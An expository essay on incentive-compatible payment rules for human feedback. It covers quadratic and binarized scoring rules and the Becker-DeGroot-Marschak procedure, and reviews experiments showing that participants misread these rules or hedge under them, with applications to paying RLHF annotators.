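# Incentive schemes that human feedback providers do not understand

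## What a truthful payment rule is, and how it can be misread

An incentive scheme for human feedback is a rule that determines how much people are paid for their judgments. Economists use such rules to learn what participants in experiments believe, and companies can use them to pay annotators, the people who label, compare or rate outputs, often to train or evaluate AI models. Suppose an annotator has read two answers to the same question and is 80 percent sure that answer A is better than B. What payment rule would lead her to report 80 percent, rather than 60 or 100?

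A flat fee gives a rater no reason to lie, but also no reason to read carefully. Letting her win a prize with a chance equal to the probability she gave to whichever answer turns out better would reward her for exaggerating. Suppose she thinks answer A has an 80 percent chance of being better. If she says 80, she wins 80 percent of the time when A is better and 20 percent of the time when B is, which comes to 68 percent overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If she says 100, she wins whenever A is better, which raises her overall chance to 80 percent.

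### Where the judgments go

The best-known use of such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict those preferences. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People also grade finished models, probe them for harmful behavior and, in some experiments, judge debates between AI systems.

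Careless labels make a reward model underestimate how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A common reward model gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that people prefer A to B at e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If 80 percent of the labels favor A, the scores end up about 1.39 apart. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an inattentive annotator as one who flips a coin. If coin flips make up half the labels, the share favoring A falls to 65 percent and the gap in scores to about 0.62. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not average out this error, because it only makes the model's estimate of the weakened preference more precise. Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20 percent in many preference datasets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds strategic and ideological motives to the possible causes, and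 concludes that the design of incentives matters before anyone trains a reward model.

No payment formula can elicit a judgment that an annotator doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators have no settled opinion on the value-laden questions they are asked, and answer because the task requires it. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators in their experiments, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

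The employer also has to decide whose judgment it wants. When OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early language model trained with human feedback, its researchers set a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with their own labels, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). Applicants therefore had reason to report what the researchers thought, which by the researchers' own account was roughly what they intended. Whether a report is "truthful" depends on the question being asked. For the annotator above, the question is whether A is better, and we assume for now that an expert will later settle it.

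### A rule that pays for the truth

A payment rule is incentive compatible if, in theory, a participant does best by reporting truthfully. Under a strategyproof rule, such as a majority vote between two options, truth is best whatever the other participants do. Under a weaker kind of rule, truth is best only if the others are truthful too. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, puts several rules that score a person against other people's reports in this weaker group. If an annotator suspects that her fellow raters just click on the longer answer, such a rule may pay her to do the same. Employers still have a reason to consider these rules because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a preference between two answers typically has no true label, so there may be no expert who can settle the matter.

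When the truth becomes known, a stronger guarantee is available. A proper scoring rule pays people for stating a probability, and their expected payment is highest when they state what they actually believe. The payment depends only on the person's own report and the event itself, not on anyone else's behavior. *Incentive Compatible Belief Elicitation*, a set of lecture slides by Healy (2026), traces the oldest example, the quadratic rule, to a 1950 paper by Brier. Its modern form, the binarized scoring rule, pays in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money, so that attitudes to risk should not matter.

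The annotator reports q, the probability that A is better, as a fraction between 0 and 1. She wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if A turns out better, and 1 − q² if B does. The first two payoff columns below come from *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022), which used an $8 prize and asked about colored urns instead of answers. The last column averages the two, weighted by her belief of 80 percent.

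| Report that A is better | Chance of prize if A is better | Chance of prize if B is better | Overall chance at a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The same holds for any belief. Let p be the true belief. The overall chance of winning is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]

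Multiplying out gives 1 − p + 2pq − q². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) depends only on how uncertain she is, so she cannot change it through her report. Her report q affects only (q − p)², the squared distance between what she reports and what she believes. That penalty is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so her single best report is what she actually believes.

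Squaring the error also gives the rule a practical weakness, because the penalty for a small misreport is tiny. A report 10 points off lowers the chance of winning by 0.1², or one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on an $8 prize. A report 5 points off costs 2 cents. A bigger prize would raise these sums, but a cleverer formula would not help much. Healy shows that, among rules that pay in chances of a fixed prize, the quadratic one already makes the weakest local incentive for truth as strong as it can be. Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less information. If the employer asks only which answer is more likely to be better, and pays the prize for a correct pick, the annotator wins 80 percent of the time with an honest answer and 20 percent with a dishonest one, but the employer no longer learns how sure she was.

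The table can also tempt the annotator to report less confidence than she has, because moving from 80 to 70 loses her 5 points if A is better and gains her 15 if B is. Healy's slides show that any smooth, strictly proper rule has a similar imbalance, including the quadratic one. For a small step away from a belief of 80 percent, the gain if B is better must be four times the loss if A is better, because the odds are four to one and the expected gain and loss have to balance. The imbalance grows as the annotator gets closer to certainty.

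### Four things that can happen to a correct rule

The algebra shows what the annotator should do if she wants the prize and reads the rule correctly. Schlag and colleagues list understanding the scheme as a separate assumption from incentive compatibility, and add another assumption that people can translate their beliefs into a number. Even when a rule is correct on paper, an annotator may ignore it, misread it, understand but dislike it, or learn its effects from repeated payoffs without understanding it.

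If the annotator ignores the payment rule, her report depends on her honesty and effort. It may be a careful 80, or a 50 that she clicked to get to the next task. Schlag and colleagues warn that bored or tired participants may click through belief questions in this way. Reports that stay the same when the experimenter changes the formula or the stakes are a sign that the rule is being ignored. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that an annotator used the rule, because an honest annotator who never looked at it gives the same answer as one who worked through the algebra. But if the experimenter replaces the quadratic formula with the plan described earlier that rewards exaggeration, an annotator who is trying to earn more should move to 100, while one who ignores the rule should stay at 80.

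An annotator who misreads the rule does respond to it, but to the wrong version of it. Economists call a mistaken belief about how choices lead to payoffs a game form misconception, as distinct from an unusual preference. For example, she might plausibly average the two payoff columns without weighting them by her belief. A report of 80 then seems to give a 66 percent chance of winning (the midpoint of 96 and 36) and a report of 50 seems to give 75 percent, so if she wants to win she reports 50. To detect this, an experimenter can ask her what a given report would earn, or give her a calculator that does the weighting. If her reports then move to 80, the misreading was the cause. Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues (2010) noted that experimenters had regularly failed to make the quadratic rule clear. Their results suggested that fixing this took both a different display of the score and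 a short learning period.

She may also understand the rule but dislike what it offers. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with a quadratic rule that pays in money. An analyst believes that a project has a 75 percent chance of success. If he reports 75 percent, he earns 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. If he reports 50 percent, he earns 75 either way. If he is cautious enough, he can rationally choose the certain 75.

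Paying in chances of a prize should remove that motive, since the only outcomes are winning and not winning. But this works only for people who multiply their own belief by the stated chances, and Healy describes the experimental evidence for that assumption as mostly negative outside scoring rules. Someone may be uncomfortable with a 36 percent chance if B is better and want a more even pair, which is hedging in a broad sense.

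Outside stakes can produce hedging too. Schlag and colleagues describe an experiment by Armantier and Treich in which some participants could place a separate bet on the event they were forecasting. Those participants bet more on the most likely events but reported lower probabilities for them than a control group did, which insured them against losing their bets. People seem to hedge only when they can see the opportunity. In another study that Schlag and colleagues review, a sizable number of people hedged in a simple coordination game, where the chance to do so was obvious, but not in a more complicated one.

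Hedging and misreading are easy to confuse because both can produce a pull to center, the tendency to report a probability closer to 50 percent than the true one. They differ in how people respond to a good explanation. A person who hedges can say correctly that 80 gives the best overall chance and will still choose 60. If the motive is caution about money, a separate measure of each person's attitude to risk should also predict who reports closer to 50 percent.

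Finally, an annotator may learn which reports pay best without learning why. In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) studied an improper rule, one under which some report other than the truth pays best. They first screened participants so that risk attitudes would not interfere. Over many rounds people behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced ones could miss the profitable lie at first and learned it through experience, since the instructions alone were apparently not enough.

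Experience probably could not teach the annotator to report truthfully under the quadratic rule in the same way, at least if she sees only whether she won. A report of 80 wins 84 percent of the time, and a report of 70 wins 83 percent. She would have to try each about 11,000 times before a gap that small stood out from luck by the usual two standard errors. Under the plan that rewards exaggeration, the gap between saying 80 and saying 100 is 12 points, and about a hundred tries of each would be enough. Showing her the chance she earned each round would speed up learning, though it would also show her how poorly she does when the unlikely answer wins. Learning of this kind shows up as a drift over rounds that appears only with feedback. If she has learned only a habit, she will also carry it over to a new formula under which it no longer pays.

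### What it takes for a rule to work on people

Danz and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper that a rule should be incentive compatible in practice as well as in theory. A behaviorally incentive compatible rule is one whose incentives, once known, actually move real people toward truthful reports. They set two conditions and call both weak:

- Information about the incentives should increase truthful reports.
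- Most people, offered the bare payoffs, should choose the option that the theory calls best.

To check the first, an experimenter gives everyone the same task under the same rule and tells everyone that honesty maximizes their chance of winning, but shows only some of them the payoff numbers. The task must have a known answer, such as a stated 80 percent chance that an urn is red, so that the experimenter can count false reports. These are reports that differ from the probability the participant was given, and they need not be lies. Comparing the two groups tests whether seeing the payoffs reduces false reports. This is a harder test than checking whether people are accurate, because if most people would report honestly for no reward, accurate reports are not evidence that the formula works.

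To test the second condition, experimenters show participants a list of payoff pairs like the ones in the table, tell them the probability that each side of the pair will count, and ask them to pick one pair. Participants don't report a belief, so confusion about how to state one cannot explain a bad choice. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024), in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, call such tests direct, and tests of behavior within the mechanism indirect. The binarized rule failed both of the 2022 conditions in their experiments at Pittsburgh.

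*Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) uses the name "behavioral incentive compatibility" for something else, the practice of building people's mistakes into economic forecasts. A failure on either condition also doesn't show what caused it. A participant who picks the 75/75 pair at a belief of 80 percent may have averaged the columns wrongly, or may have worked out the chances correctly and wanted the even pair anyway. An experimenter still needs the calculator to find out which.

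## The two-dollar card and sellers who mistook the pricing rule

Experimenters can recognize a misreading more easily when they know exactly what the honest answer is. Economists have used this idea to test the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, which measures how much money an object is worth to someone. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published it in 1964, and Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, counted at least 3,400 citations. In theory the procedure rewards honest prices, but in four classroom and laboratory experiments, fewer than one seller in five named the right price on the first attempt.

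### How the procedure works

The version for sellers has three steps:

1. The seller receives an object and names the lowest price at which she would sell it.
2. A random draw sets a price, which she cannot influence.
3. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the object.

The price she names therefore affects whether she sells, but not how much she receives if she does. Suppose the object is a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2. If she names $3 and the draw is $2.50, she keeps a $2 card that she could have sold for $2.50. If she names $1 and the draw is $1.50, she sells a $2 card for $1.50. Naming $2 avoids both mistakes. It is at least as good as any other price whatever the draw, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter.

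How much a wrong price costs depends on the range of possible draws. Let v be the value of the card, b the price she names and P the top of the range, with every price from zero to P equally likely. If b is above v, she loses p − v whenever the drawn price p falls between the two. Averaged over all draws, that comes to

(b − v)² / 2P

and the same formula holds when b is below v. As with the quadratic scoring rule, small errors are cheap. The table works this out for the $2 card when the range runs from $0 to $6.

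| Price named | Average earnings under the actual rule | Average earnings if she received the price she named |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.25 | $1.17 |
| $2 | $3.33 | $2.00 |
| $3 | $3.25 | $2.50 |
| $4 | $3.00 | $2.67 |
| $5 | $2.58 | $2.50 |

The last column shows a different rule, a first-price auction, in which successful bidders trade at the price they named. A seller who thinks she faces that rule has a good reason to ask for more than $2, since selling a $2 card for $2 gains her nothing. She would earn the most on average by asking for $4, halfway between the card's value and the top of the range. Under the actual rule, asking for $4 costs her 33 cents on average.

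### What the students did with the card

Cason and Plott gave students a card of this kind in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (working paper 2012, journal article 2014). According to *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (Drichoutis and Nayga, 2020), which recreated the experiment on a computer, Cason and Plott ran theirs on paper in introductory classes and paid no participation fee. Each student wrote an asking price on the front of the card, then removed a piece of tape to uncover the drawn price on the back. Only 16.7 percent asked for a price within 5 cents of $2.

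On a second attempt the share rose to 31.1 percent. By then the students had seen one drawn price and could work out what their first card had earned them, but a single draw provides little feedback. Suppose a seller in the example above named $4 and expects to receive $4 if she sells. If the draw is $1 or $3, she keeps the card, as she expected, although at $3 she may regret missing the sale. Only a draw above $4, which would happen a third of the time, contradicts her belief, because she then receives the drawn price, say $5, instead of $4.

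The errors did not look like random slips around $2. Cason and Plott concluded that some students thought the lowest offer would win and be paid the price it named. After uncovering the draw, the students also answered two questions about the task, and some said they should be paid amounts that fit this belief. Those answers are better evidence than the prices, because a high asking price can have many causes, while a student who expects to receive her own asking price has misunderstood the rule. Cason and Plott accepted that other misconceptions were possible.

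### What a mistake can be mistaken for

If the students had been selling coffee mugs, an economist who saw them ask far more than buyers would pay might have concluded that owning a mug makes people value it more (the endowment effect). Nobody could prove that explanation wrong for a mug, but it is much harder to believe for a card worth $2 in cash. Cason and Plott argued more broadly that mistakes can "masquerade" as unusual preferences, and that economists should not assume a choice reveals what someone wants until they know what the person thought the choice would do. Such mistakes don't explain every gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Bartling, Engl and Weber, whose 2015 paper Späth cites, argued that a gap can arise even when people understand the rule.

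*The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice* reports that sellers' prices tended to move with the upper limit of the range of possible prices, although the limit gives an honest seller no reason to change her price. According to the same chapter, experimenters had been so sure of the procedure that they often told participants it was in their interest to report their true prices. Sellers who believed they were in a first-price auction would deliberately raise their prices when the limit rose. For a $2 card, raising the limit from $6 to $8 would raise the best price under that belief from $4 to $5. The result could also be read as anchoring, a tendency to drift toward whatever number one has just seen.

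Chou and colleagues (2009) found that a misunderstanding can also be mistaken for an inability to reason. In their game, two players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closer to two-thirds of the average of the two numbers wins. If one player says 30 and the other 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30. The target is always below the midpoint of the two numbers, so the lower number always wins. Zero is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it is never worse than any other number, whatever the opponent picks.

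Many people still choose something higher, and researchers had taken this to mean that people are fundamentally unable to think strategically. Chou and colleagues presented the game in several ways, and some participants failed to recognize it when the description was abstract. When the researchers turned it into a simple equivalent game in a familiar setting, participants made the dominant choice, so they were evidently capable of the reasoning. It is unclear how the familiar setting helped. It may have corrected a wrong belief about the payoffs or just made the right answer feel natural.

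### One misconception does not explain everything

If sellers mistake the procedure for a first-price auction, they should make good offers when they are actually in one. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) ran new tests of this idea in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. They first repeated the original experiment and found even fewer correct prices, 7.9 percent on the first attempt and 13.5 percent on the second. They then compared behavior under the two rules. When participants saw both tasks side by side, they treated them as the same, even though the researchers had warned them that the tasks differed.

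That result partly supports Cason and Plott, because participants clearly missed a difference in the rules. But someone can fail to tell two rules apart without having a clear idea of either. Bull and colleagues concluded that the misconception fitting the original prices could not also explain behavior in closely related tasks. At the least, some participants must have been making other mistakes.

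Drichoutis and Nayga reached a similar conclusion with 269 students in Athens. Their card was worth €5 and the drawn price could range from €0 to €8, so the honest price was €5 and the best first-price offer was €6.50. About half the students faced the actual procedure and the rest faced a first-price rule. The two sets of instructions differed only in the phrase that told students whether they would sell at the posted price or at their own offer price. While they decided, some students had to remember one letter and others six.

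Among students who faced the actual procedure with one letter to remember, about 8 percent priced the card within 5 cents of €5 the first time and 17 percent the second time. Hardly any of the others made the mistake Cason and Plott described, since only about 2 percent of offers were close to €6.50. Offers also differed between the two rules, so students apparently noticed the changed phrase. When students had six letters to remember, offers near €5 became rarer and offers near €6.50 rose to about 11 percent, but based on the researchers' statistical model, these students seemed to be choosing almost at random. Students who did better on a reasoning test made fewer poor offers under the actual procedure.

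The Athens data are weaker evidence against the first-price misconception than the 2 percent figure suggests. Even in the real first-price auction, only about a tenth of offers from students with one letter to remember were near €6.50, so a student who was convinced she was in that auction could easily have made a different offer. Drichoutis and Nayga also directly estimated the share of choices that fit the misconception at 8 percent, with a standard error of 29 percentage points. That estimate is compatible with almost no students having the misconception or with half of them having it.

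Späth varied the value of the object. In his laboratory in Potsdam, 75 participants could sell an object worth 30 units and another 75 an object worth 60, with prices drawn from 0 to 100. The instructions were short and contained no examples. Only 5 percent of participants with the 30-unit object and 13 percent of those with the 60-unit object named a price that maximized their earnings. Participants still responded to value, naming an average price of 54 for the 30-unit object and 73 for the 60-unit object. Späth concluded that the procedure is unreliable for measuring what a single object is worth but suitable for comparing objects.

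That recommendation needs a qualification, because the true values were 30 units apart and the average prices only 19. A researcher would have ranked the objects correctly but underestimated the difference between them by more than a third. A first-price misconception would lead to prices of 65 and 80, a gap of 15. The most common price for the more valuable object was 80, but the most common prices for the less valuable one were 50 and 60, which fits the misconception less well.

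Indifference may explain part of the scatter in participants' prices, but it can't easily explain why the prices were too high. Participants had little reason to care, since one unit was worth one euro cent and naming 73 for the more valuable object instead of 60 cost them less than a cent on average. But people who chose at random would have averaged about 50, below the honest price of 60, and these participants averaged well above 60. Späth also found that participants who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to price correctly, by roughly 12 percentage points for each extra minute. He took this as a sign that misreading was a cause, though careful people may also be better at working out the answer.

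These results have at least one large exception. Späth notes that Burchardi and colleagues (2021) found about 86 percent of bids to be rational in an experiment in Uganda. The procedure therefore does not always lead to low rates of rational bidding, and how experimenters teach it may matter a great deal.

Simplifying the task has had less success. Brown, Liu and Tsoi, in *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?*, gave sellers objects of known value and tried three alternatives with the same incentives:

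- a clock on which the price falls step by step
- the original procedure with extra help in understanding the payoffs
- a list of descending prices, a format that experimenters also use for beliefs

The list seemed to reduce misconceptions, but prices were no more accurate overall. Neither of the other versions did better than the original. If the first-price misconception had caused most of the errors, reducing it should have made prices more accurate. Like Bull and colleagues' tests, this result suggests that some sellers misread the rule as a first-price auction, while many others make errors for reasons that nobody has identified.

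### When only the seller knows the value

All of these experiments depend on the researchers knowing the value. Because Cason and Plott knew that the card was worth $2, they could count the wrong prices and compare them with the prices that a particular misreading of the rule would produce. Researchers usually don't know the value. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) makes this point about auctions outside the laboratory, where it is hard to tell whether people bid truthfully because observers usually don't know what the object is worth to each bidder.

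The same problem arises in measuring opinions about AI-written text. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants rated the outputs of four language models and then stated the most they would pay, out of a $15 bonus, for premium access to the one they preferred. This was the buyer's version of the procedure, in which a participant whose bid is high enough pays the drawn price rather than the bid. A $5 bid could come from a rater who values access at $5, or from one who values it at $10 but believes she will have to pay whatever she bids. Under that belief, bidding half of what access is worth to her is the best choice if all prices from zero up are equally likely. The researchers explained the rule in advance but did not carry out the purchases, so raters also had no money at stake.

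Späth suggests using an object of known value to test whether participants understand the procedure. The researchers could have asked the rater to price a $2 card before she bid on the model. If she named $2, a misreading would become a less likely explanation for her $5 bid, but they still would not know whether access was worth $5 to her. Similarly, an employer could use a question with a known answer to test whether the annotator understands how she will be paid, but the test would not show whether she really is 80 percent sure, as she says, that answer A is better.

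## Explaining the binarized scoring rule made reports less truthful

Researchers could count wrong prices for the $2 card because they knew the right one. Danz and colleagues tested the binarized scoring rule the same way at the University of Pittsburgh. They told participants the exact probability of an event and asked them to report it. Participants who could see how each report would affect their chances of winning gave false reports almost twice as often as those who knew only that honesty was the best policy.

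### Why the rule pays in chances of a prize

When the quadratic rule pays in money, caution can pull a report toward 50 percent, as in the earlier example of the analyst. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, proposed a way to remove that motive:

1. The participant reports a probability as a fraction between 0 and 1.
2. The experimenter squares the gap between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
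3. A computer draws a random number. The participant wins a fixed prize if her squared error is below that number, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or nothing.

If the random number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a report of 80 percent wins 96 percent of the time when the event happens, because the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04.

Caution stops mattering because only two results are possible. Let P be her overall chance of winning, and let u(win) and u(lose) be the value she places on each result. Her expected value is

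u(lose) + P × [u(win) − u(lose)]

However cautious she is, she maximizes this by maximizing P, which is largest when she reports honestly. The proof also covers some theories in which people give too much or too little weight to particular probabilities.

Economists had reason to doubt that this would work in practice. The idea of paying in lottery tickets goes back to at least 1961. In an early version of the article, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), Hossain and Okui acknowledged an experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink in which lottery tickets did not make participants neutral toward risk and performed much worse than money. Hossain and Okui therefore compared the two rules themselves, with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students knew how many balls of each color were in an urn and reported the chance of drawing a particular color, once under each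 rule. Their reports were closer to the truth under the rule that made the prize depend on chance.

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, pointed out that Hossain and Okui had dropped some of the least accurate reports from their analysis. They repeated the comparison with 120 students in Melbourne, kept every report, and compared students who had so far used only one of the rules. Among cautious students, reports of probabilities other than 50 percent missed by an average of 9 percentage points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic one. Other students showed no clear difference. Caution seems to distort reports when the rule pays in money, and paying in chances seems to help. But neither experiment included a group that made the same reports without seeing any payoffs, so the binarized rule could have done better than the quadratic rule in both and still have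 done worse than a simple request for honesty.

### The trade a participant sees

Suppose a participant knows there is an 80 percent chance that a computer has selected a red urn rather than a blue one. The table shows how her chance of winning changes if she reports a lower probability for red. It restates the earlier payoffs from Danz and colleagues as changes from an honest report.

| Report instead of 80% | If the urn is red | If the urn is blue | Overall |
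|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% falls to 91% | 36% rises to 51% | 84% falls to 83% |
| 60% | 96% falls to 84% | 36% rises to 64% | 84% falls to 80% |
| 50% | 96% falls to 75% | 36% rises to 75% | 84% falls to 75% |

Reporting 70 loses her 1 point on average, because a 0.8 chance of losing 5 points is an expected loss of 4, and a 0.2 chance of gaining 15 is an expected gain of 3. It can still look like the better choice if she compares the 5-point loss with the 15-point gain without multiplying each by its probability.

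The trade looks even better when she is almost certain that the urn is red. If the true chance of red is 99 percent and she reports 89 percent, her chance of winning falls by about 1 percentage point if the urn is red and rises by about 19 if it is blue. Her overall chance of winning again falls by only one point.

### The Pittsburgh experiment

Each of the experiment's ten periods began with two urns on the screen, one with mostly red balls and one with mostly blue. The computer picked an urn by rolling a ten-sided die, and the participant, who knew the odds, guessed the chance that it had picked the red one. If the red urn had an 8-in-10 chance, her honest first guess was 80 percent. She guessed again after seeing a ball from the selected urn, and once more after seeing a second ball. The first guess is the cleanest test of honesty because she only had to repeat a number she had just read.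 At the end, the computer picked two of her thirty guesses for payment, each with an $8 prize.

Danz and colleagues ran five versions with about 60 undergraduates in each. Everyone read that the most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. What else they learned depended on the version:

- Full information: the rule in words, the two chances of winning for any report they tried on the screen, and the chance they had earned after each period
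- Calculator: all of the above, plus a tool that combined the two chances into one overall chance
- No numbers: only the size of the prize
- Feedback only: the size of the prize, and the chance they had earned after each period
- Description: the size of the prize and the rule in words, with no examples or feedback

The next table gives the percentage of first guesses that were false reports. Its last two columns show the direction of the error when the stated chance was 20, 30, 70 or 80 percent. The table omits a small remainder that fell on the wrong side of 50.

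| Version | All first guesses | Stated chance of 50% | Other stated chances | Of these, toward 50% | Of these, toward the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| No numbers | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback only, periods 1–2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback only, periods 9–10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |
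| Description | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

The versions barely differ when the stated chance is 50 percent, where the honest report also evens out the two chances. At the other stated chances, full information raised the share of false reports from 20.3 to 52.8 percent. About two-thirds of the increase came from the pull to center. On average, participants with full information moved their reports about 9 points toward the center when the stated chance was 20 or 80 percent, and about 3 points when it was 30 or 70.

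These false reports were rarely accidental. The average false report under full information missed by 17 points. Even if reports within 5 points count as honest, 40.6 percent of reports at stated chances other than 50 percent were false with full information, compared with 14.7 percent with no numbers, according to the online appendices of Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022). Only 15 percent of participants with full information gave the right number in all ten periods, compared with 50 percent of those who saw no numbers. The rate of false reports under full information stayed about the same from the first period to the last, so practice didn't help.

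Confusion about the task cannot explain the difference, because both groups had the same task. The group without numbers did well even though its members had little idea how the rule worked. They could ask for the details at the end of the session, but only one of the 60 did.

The later guesses show a similar pattern. After seeing a ball, a participant must work out a new probability, so an inaccurate guess may still be honest. Danz and colleagues therefore counted guesses of exactly 50 percent when the correct answer was far from 50. With full information, 11.6 percent of guesses were exactly 50, compared with 2.9 percent without numbers.

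### What participants learned from feedback

Participants in the feedback-only version started out as honest as the group shown no numbers. By the last two periods, their rate of false reports had risen from 21.7 to 34.2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from the rate under full information. This is useful evidence because the same people changed their behavior as they learned about the payoffs.

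Most of the increase in errors came from reports that were too extreme, which rose from 15.4 to 27.5 percent. Reports that leaned toward 50 rose from 3.1 to 8.7 percent. This pattern does not fit well with Danz and colleagues' description of a growing bias toward the center, but each figure is based on only about 70 reports, so the direction is uncertain.

If the pattern is real, the form of the feedback may explain it. A participant who reports 80 percent gets a 96 percent chance of winning the prize when the likely urn comes up, which happens four times out of five. Each time, she may think that a higher report would have given her a better chance. A participant with full information sees both chances before she reports, so the poor chance in the unlikely case is harder to overlook. The feedback version therefore supports the claim that learning about the payoffs reduces honesty, but provides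 little evidence about the pull to center.

### A rule in words and a choice without beliefs

In the description version, the instructions explained the rule using two random numbers between 1 and 100. If the urn was red, the participant won when her guess was at least as large as either number. If it was blue, she won when her guess was smaller than either number.

These two sentences give the whole rule, so a participant who was good at probability could have worked out the entire payoff table from them. When the urn is red, she loses only if both random numbers exceed her guess. For a guess of 80, the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so she wins 96 percent of the time. When the urn is blue, she loses if neither number exceeds her guess, and for the same guess the chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent.

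Participants in this version gave false reports 24.5 percent of the time, close to the rate among participants shown no numbers, and their errors did not lean toward 50. Danz and colleagues doubt that many of them saw the tempting trade in the rule. Most apparently read it and followed the advice to be accurate. Experimenters can therefore disclose the rule this way without making reports much less truthful, though Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with incentives that work best when people do not understand them.

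The researchers tested the bare payoffs directly in another study, where 162 participants chose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red ticket and a blue one. Participants chose twice, knowing that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 percent in one choice and 30 percent in the other. Nobody told them which pair was best.

Most participants failed to choose the pair with the highest overall chance. When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, 50.6 percent chose a pair that was too even and 19.8 percent chose one that was too lopsided, so at most about 30 percent chose correctly. When it had a 30 percent chance, the figures were 38.3 and 18.5 percent, so at most about 43 percent chose correctly.

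Taking an even pair was not always a trivial mistake. Someone who chose the 75/75 pair when the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting gave up 9 points, worth 72 cents if the computer picked that choice for payment. These choices show that the payoffs attract people to the middle even when they have no belief to report.

### Misunderstanding, hedging and indifference

The calculator gives the best available evidence on whether people miscalculated or were hedging. Danz and colleagues used it to divide up the false reports at stated chances other than 50 percent:

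- The group with no numbers still gave false reports 20.3 percent of the time, which is 38 percent of the full-information rate of 52.8. The researchers attribute this part to the task itself, for example to confusion about the question.
- The calculator lowered the rate from 52.8 to 39.8 percent. This drop is about 25 percent of the full-information rate, and they attribute it to participants who could not combine the two chances by themselves.
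- The remaining gap, between 39.8 and 20.3 percent, is about 37 percent of the full-information rate. They attribute it to other features of the incentives, such as the opportunity to hedge.

Excluding errors that come from the task itself, failure to combine the chances explains about two-fifths of the false reports, and something else explains the rest. These shares are rough because, judging by the standard errors, the calculator's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 26 points (half of all false reports).

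The calculator may also be an imperfect measure of misunderstanding. It helped mainly those who did well on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, so some people probably ignored it or could not follow it. That would make 25 percent too low. But its instructions also repeated that honesty gave the best chance and asked participants to type in their "true guess". This may have made some people more honest without improving their arithmetic, which would make 25 percent too high.

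Almost all of the calculator's effect was on reports that erred toward 50, which fell from 28.3 to 16.9 percent. Without numbers, the rate was 5.8 percent. So about half of the increase over that rate disappeared when participants could see their overall chance, which suggests that bad arithmetic caused that half. Any hedging is most likely in the other half, but that half also includes anyone who misused the calculator.

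In a survey after the experiment, some participants explained their reports. One wrote that they were "pretty risk adverse" and mostly stayed near 50, because this gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Another wrote that keeping both chances at 75 percent was "my best chance of making the most money". The first remark sounds like hedging and the second is a mistake about the payoffs, but both would lead to the same reports. Danz and colleagues cite such remarks as anecdotal evidence that people distorted their reports on purpose. They also measured participants' attitudes to risk by having them choose between gambles and sure amounts of money, and these attitudes did not predict who gave false reports. If people were hedging, ordinary caution about money was probably not the reason.

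Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson's 2020 working paper, *Belief Elicitation*, concluded that false reports seemed to result from a biased perception of the incentives. The published article leaves more room for the possibility that some people perceived the incentives correctly but wanted something other than the highest overall chance of winning the prize.

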